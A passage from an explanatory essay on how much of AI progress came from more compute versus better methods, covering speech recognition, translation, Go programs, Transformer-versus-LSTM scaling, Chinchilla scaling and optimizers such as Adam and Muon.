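Hernandez and Brown compare their 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the same seven years, doubling at that rate makes hardware 11 times as efficient. Better methods therefore did more than better chips to lower the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy, and together they cut it by a factor of nearly 500.

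Another comparison supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months after 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Moore's law would account for only a 7-fold increase. The rest came from spending more money to use more chips and run them for longer.

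Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare them is to count doublings.

| Question | Factor from compute | Factor from methods | Methods' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made AlexNet's accuracy cheaper, 2012 to 2019? | 11 (hardware efficiency) | 44 | 61% |
| What increased the effective compute of the largest runs, 2012 to 2018? | 300,000 (all extra FLOP) | 25 | 20% |

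The second row uses ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain because the compute figure stops in 2018. Multiplying the two factors gives Hernandez and Brown's estimate that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold in six years. By their estimate, matching the largest systems of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute, along with a correspondingly larger network and more data.

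Hernandez and Brown rightly call this estimate of effective compute more speculative than the rest of their paper. The 300,000-fold increase in training compute comes from a program that plays Go, while the 25-fold efficiency gain comes from programs that name objects in photographs. The efficiency gain was also measured on training runs no larger than AlexNet's, so applying it to runs 300,000 times as large assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. Hernandez and Brown think 25 is too low if anything, because they found faster gains in translation and games and because the figure doesn't count the first time a system reaches a new capability. They are unsure whether hardware or methods contributed more to effective compute, but the true efficiency gain would have to be 12,000 times the measured one to match the increase in training compute.

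Both rows of the table are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The price of hardware is the right comparison for estimating how soon a known capability will become affordable, while total compute is the right one for explaining how the largest systems got better. This is because a model's error depends on the operations that went into it, regardless of who paid for them or what they cost.

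The gap between the two has widened since. In mid-2026 the research organization Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for AlexNet. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the fall in hardware cost for a given performance at 30% a year, which would make arithmetic only about 100 times cheaper over the 13 years between the two models. According to a November 2026 update from Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing cost growth by compute growth gives the same 30% annual fall in the price of compute, so higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the doublings in compute.

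Neither row covers ImageNet, where training compute grew far more slowly at first. Hernandez and Brown trained the main networks for the same 90 passes through the data, so their results can be compared directly. The plain VGG-11 used ten times AlexNet's compute and cut the five-guess error from 21.0% to 13.2%, while ResNet-50 used only five times AlexNet's compute and reached 7.2%. Their VGG-11 did about two points worse than the standard re-implementation, which slightly exaggerates ResNet-50's advantage. But even at the re-implementation's 11.4%, VGG-11 made over 50% more errors than ResNet-50 with twice the compute. Between 2012 and 2015, then, researchers improved image recognition mainly by changing the method, while the largest training runs elsewhere grew mostly through higher spending.

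## Speech recognition, translation and Go

The speech recognition and translation systems that neural networks replaced had also learned a good deal from data. People designed their overall structure and chose their inputs, and training set their parameters. The older Go programs relied mainly on search.

### Speech: an old design with more layers

For decades, most speech recognizers were hidden Markov models, which treat each word as a chain of speech sounds and each sound as a chain of states, usually three. The recognizer cut a recording into short slices called frames, calculated how well each frame fit each state, and searched for the words that best explained the whole recording. It calculated the fit with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves. It learned the shapes of the curves in training, but the measurements they applied to came from what *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic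 Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls "highly engineered preprocessing".

Around 1990, researchers tried replacing the Gaussian mixture with a neural network that took in several frames and gave a probability for each state. These networks had one or two hidden layers and ignored how neighbouring sounds change each other. Their improvement over Gaussian mixtures was too small to displace them. Hinton and colleagues say that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could train many layers on a lot of data. Researchers were still enlarging the same basic design in 1999, when Ellis and Morgan, in *Size matters*, tested networks with one large hidden layer and 54 outputs, one for each phonetic category.

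The networks that overtook Gaussian mixtures kept the hidden Markov model. They had more layers and much finer outputs, which distinguished versions of a sound by the sounds before and after it. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tested them on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with the networks. The network had 9,304 outputs, and Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in a short paper with the same title, add that researchers had long assumed a network couldn't predict thousands of such outputs accurately.

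Hinton and colleagues break the gain into steps, using a second set of Switchboard test calls.

| System | Weights (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 23.6% |
| Network with 1 hidden layer, one frame at a time | 43.6 | 26.0% |
| With 5 neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| With 7 hidden layers | 45.1 | 17.1% |
| With training frames relabelled by the network | 45.1 | 16.4% |
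| With the smallest weights removed | 15.2 | 16.1% |

Depth made the largest difference, 5.3 percentage points, even though the deep network had no more weights than the shallow one. Neighbouring frames contributed 3.6 points. Yet the same article concludes that most of the gain came from neighbouring frames and the finer outputs. The table doesn't show how much the finer outputs mattered, because every network in it has them. Hinton and colleagues call them crucial on a voice-search task but give no figure.

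The finer outputs were a new idea, but they also needed more compute. In the one-layer network, about 43 million of the 43.6 million weights lead to the 9,304 outputs. With Ellis and Morgan's 54 outputs, the same hidden layer would have needed only about 250,000 such weights. Graphics cards sped up training by 10 to 100 times, which made networks of this size practical.

In *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013) tested something close to the old design, a network with one hidden layer, on a new computer. Widening that layer from 4,634 neurons to about 16,000 cut the error only from 22.6% to 22.1%. Stacking layers of 2,048 neurons worked far better. The error was 24.2% with one layer, 20.4% with two and 17.1% with seven. Extra compute therefore helped a great deal only when researchers used it to add layers. The training set stayed at 309 hours, so the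 experiment doesn't show how much a wide network could have improved with more speech.

Training deep networks didn't depend on any one invention. Layer-by-layer pretraining had revived interest in them, but on Switchboard it lowered the error by less than one percentage point, and by even less with five or more layers. Carefully scaled random starting weights worked nearly as well as pretraining when labelled speech was plentiful. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes the new systems as "quite similar to long-standing neural network acoustic modeling approaches", but with more computing power, more data and better optimization.

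More data can't explain why the network overtook the Gaussian system, since both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. But Gaussian mixtures did improve with more data, unlike the stalled image systems of 2012. A Gaussian system with 2,000 hours of speech and extra processing to adapt to each speaker got 18.6% of the words wrong on the first test set, nearly the same error rate as the network, which used less than a sixth of the data.

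The network also made some of the engineers' work less necessary. One standard correction stretches or compresses the frequency scale to allow for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. Yu and colleagues found that it removed 9% of the errors in a Gaussian system and 7% in a shallow network, but only 2% in a seven-layer network. The deep network had apparently learned to allow for most of the variation between speakers' vocal tracts itself, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

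Later progress owed more to scale. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a Cambridge team reached a word error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard in 2000 through "careful engineering", and that by 2015 several groups could easily get 12–14% with much simpler neural systems. IBM reached 8.0%, compared with an estimated 4% for people. Its report lists larger models and more data first among the ways to get there, then combining networks of different designs.

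### Translation: better results with less compute

A phrase-based translation system learns from pairs of sentences that people have already translated. One program matches up the words in each pair, and the system then builds a table of short phrases, listing their possible translations and how often each occurs. A separate language model, usually based on counts of word sequences up to five words long, scores how natural the output sounds. To translate a sentence, the system searches for the combination of phrases with the best total score. Engineers decided how to divide the system into these parts and what each part would measure.

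In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google introduced a sequence-to-sequence network that translated without a phrase table. One LSTM encoded the sentence, word by word, as a fixed-length list of numbers, from which another LSTM generated the translation. Five such networks together scored 34.8 BLEU on the English-to-French task of WMT-14, an annual translation contest. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The networks beat a standard phrase-based system, which scored 33.3, but not the best one, which scored 37.0.

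In 2016, Google began replacing the phrase-based system in its public translation service with a neural network, GNMT. GNMT had eight layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, residual connections, and attention, which lets the network use any part of the original sentence as it produces each word of the translation. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention but processed all the words of the original sentence at once instead of one at a time.

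Hernandez and Brown calculated how much less compute the Transformer needed to match each of its predecessors. The Transformer's developers gave them the points in training at which it matched each one.

| Score to match | Earlier system's compute | Transformer's full run | Share of the run needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.8 (2014 networks) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (base model) | 20% | 61-fold |
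| 39.92 (GNMT) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (big model) | 68% | 9-fold |

In the first row, 20% of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ is 6.6 × 10¹⁷, and 4.0 × 10¹⁹ divided by that is 61. (For the second row, Hernandez and Brown's appendix attributes the 68% to the base model. That is evidently a slip, because the calculation uses the big model's compute, and the table on OpenAI's web page lists the big model.)

The 61-fold figure probably somewhat overstates the Transformer's advantage. The 2014 compute is for the whole group of networks, and averaging several networks is an inefficient way to raise a score. One larger network might have reached 34.8 with less compute. The 9-fold figure uses a stronger reference method, but it covers only about a year and one pair of systems.

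Both figures compare one neural network with another, so neither measures the crossover from engineered to learned systems. But they show that better methods could improve results even with less compute. The big Transformer used a sixth of GNMT's training compute, and less than the 2014 networks, yet it scored higher than all of them.

Neural systems also seemed to need enormous amounts of data. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that theirs overtook a phrase-based system only with more than 100 million words of translated text. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the settings were to blame, since they were typical of systems trained on large collections. They translated TED talks from German to English, starting from similar settings and improving the system in stages. These are the BLEU scores for two amounts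 of training text:

| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, with the earlier settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| With newer techniques | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Retuned for small data sets | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The newer techniques included dropout, layer normalization and a deeper network. Retuning included heavier dropout and a smaller vocabulary of word fragments, so that each fragment appeared often enough for the network to learn it. With 3.2 million words of training data, the newer techniques accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With 100,000 words (about 5,000 sentences), retuning contributed more than half of the final score.

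The amount of text needed to beat a phrase-based system fell from over 100 million words to 100,000, about a thousandfold. The factor is rough because the two studies used different texts, and because Koehn and Knowles gave their phrase-based system extra text for its language model, while Sennrich and Zhang did not. At 100,000 words, the neural system led by only 0.7 points. Even so, compute can hardly have been the obstacle with so few sentences. The networks were still recurrent, so the improvement didn't depend on the Transformer.

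### Go: learned judgment inside a search

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They explored a tree of possible moves and judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it and counting the wins. Hand-made patterns helped them choose plausible moves. These programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search used by earlier Go programs and added learned networks. A policy network, trained first on human games, estimated which moves were worth considering. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program no longer had to judge positions entirely by random play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

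Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for choosing moves in a later program of this kind. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + kP(c)√N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions explored after the move, and P(c) is the probability the policy network gives to it. N is the number of playouts (passes down the tree) that have tried any move from this position, n(c) is the number that have tried this move, and k is a constant. At first the second term dominates, and the search follows the policy network. A move's second term shrinks each time the search tries that move, so the search keeps choosing it only if it leads to good positions.

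AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. It played against itself, and its network learned to predict the winner and how the search had divided its playouts among the possible moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can keep learning from it, and the search improves as the network does.

DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, had no search like AlphaGo's. Its network had to choose each move directly, and in Go its only reward would have been a win or loss after perhaps 200 moves. It would have had to store in its weights what AlphaGo could work out during a game. This is good reason to expect that scaling up DQN would have taken far more compute, but Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1,000 times as much is an illustration rather than a measurement.

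They do calculate a saving for the next step, from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero. AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero and matched it 390,000 steps into its own 700,000-step training run. Multiplying 4.4 by 700,000/390,000 gives an eightfold saving in about a year. This figure is less certain than the ones for translation because DeepMind compared AlphaZero with a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, while the longest AlphaGo Zero run took 40 days. If the compute estimate is for the longer run, the true saving was much smaller, and there may have been none.

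### KataGo's 50-fold saving

The reduction in compute is better documented for Wu's own program, KataGo. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics cards, or 1.4 card-years. ELF had used 2,000 cards of the same type for about two weeks, or 74 card-years, which is 53 times as much. Wu also roughly estimated the arithmetic each program needed for self-play and again found a factor of about 50.

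The factor of 50 holds only against ELF. Against Leela Zero, a volunteer project, Wu found a factor of about 10. AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips, so it can't be compared directly in card-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo with improving on programs such as ELF by "several orders of magnitude", but a factor of 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

To see how much each component contributed, Wu removed one at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

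| Component removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games get played | 1.37-fold |
| Trying unlikely moves without teaching the network to prefer them | 1.25-fold |
| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65-fold |
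| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55-fold |

These factors multiply to only 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks the tests understate the gains, because they lasted only two days and several components were still becoming more useful at the end. He attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Using ELF as the reference probably matters too. KataGo averaged 400 playouts per move for most of its run, while ELF used 1,600, so part of the saving may come from better tuning.

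Knowledge of Go still helped. The techniques in the last two rows depend on it and together account for a factor of 2.6, compared with 3.6 for the four general techniques. Predicting who will own each point is useful because a wrong prediction about one corner shows where the network made a mistake, which can't be learned from the loss of a game alone.

### Comparing the three crossovers

Speech recognition fits the compute explanation best. Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models by about 1990, and the main change twenty years later was that they trained much larger and deeper networks on graphics cards. They still had to discover that the extra compute should go into depth and finer-grained outputs, since widening the old network barely helped.

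Translation provides the strongest evidence for the importance of new methods. The Transformer matched the 2014 networks with 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1.4 times Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for training AlexNet. On paper, someone who knew the design in 2012 could have beaten the standard phrase-based system after little more than a week of training on AlexNet's two gaming cards. That estimate ignores memory limits and the trial runs used to develop the Transformer. Even if it is too low by a factor of ten, the hardware needed for neural networks to overtake phrase-based systems existed before the method did.

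Progress in Go needed both better methods and more compute. Combining learned networks with search was a real advance in method, but it was valuable largely because it let programs turn compute into training data. More efficient training didn't end the demand for compute. KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days, and by 2022 training its latest networks had taken over 15,000, more than half of what ELF had used.

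## From recurrent networks to attention: gains that grow with compute

In 2017, the Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a group of recurrent translation networks. That factor applies to one score at one modest amount of compute, and the largest training runs have since become millions of times larger. Later experiments suggest that the Transformer's lead over recurrent networks grew as compute increased. If so, part of the progress since 2017 came from an existing method, the Transformer, becoming more valuable with more compute.

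### One state, passed from word to word

As an LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text, it carries everything it remembers in a list of numbers of fixed length, called the state. At token t it updates each number c in the list:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

Here g_t is new content, which the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. The gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new content to add. If f_t stays close to 1, information can last for many tokens, and the training signal can travel back just as far without vanishing.

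This design has two drawbacks. The state has a fixed size, so a name from 500 words ago has to share that space with everything the network has read since. The network also can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, no matter how many processors the developer has.

### How attention works

Attention gives a network direct access to earlier words. According to *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Bahdanau and colleagues first added it to a pair of recurrent networks, as a set of weights measuring how relevant each input word is to the next output word. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the recurrence and built the Transformer around attention alone.

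In each layer, a Transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to decide how much of each value to take:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing with that number. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest, so the output is mostly the first token's value. A language model also blocks the scores of later tokens, so that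 it can't use the words it is supposed to predict.

With attention, a word 500 tokens back is one step away. Because the whole training text is available from the start, a chip can process all the positions at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many, while an LSTM's work only doubles.

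Making better use of distant words lowers the loss at a given amount of compute, so it shifts the scaling curve. Parallel training doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it lets a developer finish a much larger run in a reasonable time and so move further along the curve. Comparisons measured in FLOP don't capture this speedup.

### Early signs of a steeper curve

Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the Transformers but did worse on later words, where there was more earlier text to use. The Transformers' loss also fell faster as the networks grew.

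Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found a similar difference in speech. At Amazon, they trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict upcoming slices of sound, using 23,000 hours of recordings. Both approached the same irreducible loss, but the scaling exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes. Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

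Ho and colleagues estimated the gain statistically, from published results for 103 Transformers and 127 other language models. They found that the Transformer lowers reducible loss by 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their equation applies the same percentage at every scale, so the estimate barely changes with compute, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true gain grows with compute, an equation of this kind will attribute most of the growth to general progress over time. They also didn't control for the length of text each model could process, and they note that the advantage might be larger with longer texts.

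### Small gains at small scale

In a paper from November 2025, revised in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues tested these ideas. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and reversed one improvement at a time. They measured each improvement's gain as the extra compute the altered network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
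| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linearity | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and they overlap. If they simply multiplied, the modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM at this target, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Tests that remove one part at a time measure this mismatch as well as the part's value.

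### The exponents

They then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes and fitted the formula L = E + aC^(−b), with E set at 1.9 for all three. For the older Transformer, they reverted four components to approximate the 2017 design.

| Network | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent. Taken literally, the small difference would make the newer model's advantage grow by a factor of about 1.6 for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. The LSTM's exponent is much lower, so with these values the gain from replacing LSTMs grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold.

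In the experiments, the gain from LSTMs to Transformers rose from 7.9 at the easy target to 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this growth to 2023, when a notable model on the trend they use would have taken about 10²² FLOP to train, and estimated a gain of 352 at that scale.

### A better split between weights and data

The other gain that grew with compute was the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling, which makes networks smaller and trains them on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from a formula that Hoffmann's group had fitted to its own models:

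L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network with 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens of text. The formula gives a loss of 2.22 for this network, and most of the reducible part comes from the shortage of data. The best split of the same compute would be about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.12. A developer who chose the best split could also have reached a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

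In the equations from Gundlach's group, the gain falls from 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to almost nothing near 10¹⁹, then rises to 9.4-fold at 2 × 10²³. Kaplan's group had fitted its rule to small models, where it worked well. Later researchers traced the rule's error to those small sizes, to leaving some weights out of the count, and to using the same warm-up length in every run. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar saving, a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of leading models.

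The switch to Transformers and the better split together account for a factor of about 1,300. The smaller improvements and an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models bring the total to 3,360 for 2012 to 2023. The first version of the paper gave 6,930, which was closer to Ho's estimate of 22,000. The revised total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

### Progress against which reference?

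If developers invented nothing new and only trained a larger copy of the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, its gain over LSTMs would still grow by the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, because the Transformer improves more than LSTMs do with each increase in compute. Its gain over dense Transformers would stay at a factor of 2, or 0% growth a year.

Both rates are correct, but only the second describes what researchers achieved in those years, because a rate measured against LSTMs could stay at 63% indefinitely even if no one had another new idea.

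The researcher Steven Byrnes centers his argument on this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He thinks the rapid yearly progress in Ho's estimate mostly comes from "milking ever more advantage" from a single switch. Apart from the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, he guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he bases his figure largely on the experiments of Gundlach's group, with an allowance for what they left out.

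Forethought estimated how much efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using figures from the paper's first version, it found a 155-fold gain, compared with 21,400-fold when compute follows its historical growth. At fixed compute, efficiency takes about 13 months to double, compared with about 7 months under historical growth. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer.

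Forethought also disputes the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. It cites the sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP that Tian's group predicted and another study's estimate of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, the rate measured against dense Transformers would also be above zero, again without any new invention.

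### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The factor of 352 is about 12 times anything that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards, and they extrapolated across four or five orders of magnitude in compute. The statistical error of the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, but it only reflects how closely the points follow a line. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

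Gundlach and colleagues used LSTMs with only one layer. They defend this by noting that two layers did worse at every size they tried, and that earlier studies had also found one layer best for small LSTMs. They also helped the LSTM by removing dropout, which lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the best settings at 10 million weights may not be the best at 10 billion. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 neurons of width. That rule supports using a single layer in these experiments but many layers in an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP.

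Droppo and Elibol did add layers as their LSTMs grew, and their exponents were closer together. Using their exponents, the Transformer's gain grows 8-fold over five orders of magnitude in compute, compared with 44-fold to 87-fold using those from Gundlach's group. The gap may be due to differences between speech and text, and the two groups also used different kinds of loss, but it is still a reason to suspect that 352 is too high.

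The short texts in the experiments could bias the result in either direction. The networks trained on passages of 128 tokens, which leaves few distant words for attention to use. But the LSTM's training signal went back only 32 tokens, a setting taken from older LSTM research, and that may have hurt its performance.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They cite a study in which researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset, but most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Byrnes gives data more weight. He notes that nanochat, a small language model built by Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests at a six-hundredth of the cost. His rough guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and that cheaper hardware and more efficient programs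 provided the rest. Data may matter more for such tests than for loss.

Byrnes was also puzzled that the experiments seemed to explain nearly all of Ho's estimate even though they left out the inventions that made long texts practical. Early Transformers needed so much memory for long texts that the chips sat mostly idle, and several later forms of attention reduced that need. With the lower revised total, such inventions and better data could explain some of the remaining factor of 6.5, though nobody has measured how much.

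### Recurrent networks without the handicap

Recurrent networks can scale better than the old LSTM did. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM from a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original. xLSTM stores its state as a table of numbers rather than a list, and updates it with a simpler rule that a chip can compute for a chunk of 64 tokens at once. Training can therefore run in parallel, and the computation required still grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

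Beck and colleagues trained 672 models with up to 7 billion weights and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, far beyond the experiments of Gundlach's group. At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than a dense Transformer across nearly five orders of magnitude. The exponents were almost the same, 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer at 22 tokens per weight. They come from a formula without a term for irreducible loss, so they can't be compared with the exponents above. The two did about equally well at a given network size, but xLSTM needs less arithmetic to process texts of 8,192 tokens, so the same compute can train a larger network.

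Both were trained with settings from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favored xLSTM. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that recurrence itself caused the LSTM's low exponent. It doesn't show that researchers could have done without the Transformer, because xLSTM appeared seven years after the Transformer and borrows much from it, including the layers between its recurrent steps.

### Can a change of design alter the exponent?

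Many researchers have thought that a better design rarely or never changes the exponent. Several theories derive the exponent from the training data, and some evidence supports a role for data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the exponent for the amount of data fell steadily as the training text became more complex, from artificial text based on pairs of words up to natural language. These experiments changed the data, so they don't rule out an effect of design. The same paper suggests that small models often fall short because training fails to find good weights, not because the network couldn't represent the answer. If so, better methods could change the curve's shape.

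In September 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues reported two changes to the Transformer that did raise the scaling exponent, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. One normalizes the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. The other starts with a shallower network and deepens it partway through training by copying its middle layers. With both changes, the gain over an ordinary Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. A run with eight times the compute of the largest models used to fit the curve had a gain of 1.8, slightly better than the curve predicted. The researchers project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

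This growth is slow. A hundredfold increase in compute raised the gain by 19%, while the fits from Gundlach's group imply that the same increase multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by 4.5 to 6.

The experiment also shows how easily tuning can distort an exponent. Chen and colleagues tuned every design separately. When they used the ordinary Transformer's settings for the first change, its loss rose by only 0.0078 at one size, but its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning could also have distorted the LSTM's exponent. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might narrow the gap.

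### Invention or compute?

The curves from Gundlach's group show how much the answer depends on the accounting. The table gives the reducible loss at two amounts of compute, the second far outside the measured range.

| Network | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.26 | 0.78 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 18% of that improvement if it comes before the increase in compute and 41% if it comes after. Compute accounts for the rest, which is 82% or 59%. So at least 59% of the improvement is due to compute and at least 18% to the switch, while the remaining 23% required both.

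Whether to count that last 23% depends on the question. A history of what attention was worth should include it, because developers would have lost all of it if they'd had nothing better than the old LSTM to use in place of the Transformer. But they would also have lost it if compute had stayed at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a forecast for a world with fixed compute should leave it out.

The transformer was a single invention, and its value rose after 2017 because developers bought more compute. It therefore makes less sense to spread the 23% over those later years as if it came from a stream of new ideas, as a yearly rate measured against LSTMs in effect does.

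## Optimizers, and gains that shrink when the old method is retuned

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Researchers can compare two optimizers by training the same network on the same data with each and measuring how much text each needs to reach the same loss. This should be easier than comparing LSTMs with Transformers, because the network stays the same. Yet published gains for Muon, the best-known recent optimizer, range from a factor of 2 to almost nothing, largely because researchers chose the optimizers' settings differently.

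### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Plain gradient descent subtracts ηg from each weight w, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum:

m_t = βm_(t−1) + g_t

w_(t+1) = w_t − ηm_t

With β = 0.9, a constant gradient accumulates to ten times its size, while one that changes sign at every step mostly cancels out, so the weights move faster along a steady slope.

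Adam, from 2014, also keeps an average of each weight's squared gradient:

m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

w_(t+1) = w_t − ηm_t/(√v_t + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves about as far per step as one whose gradient is always 10, so weights with small gradients don't slow down training. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

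Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix W instead of a list of separate numbers. It averages the gradient matrices G into a matrix M. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of independent directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

M_t = βM_(t−1) + (1 − β)G_t

W_(t+1) = W_t − ηsU_tV_tᵀ

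The factor s depends on the shape of the matrix. Muon may need fewer steps because a few strong directions no longer dominate each update, and the layer also learns along the weak ones.

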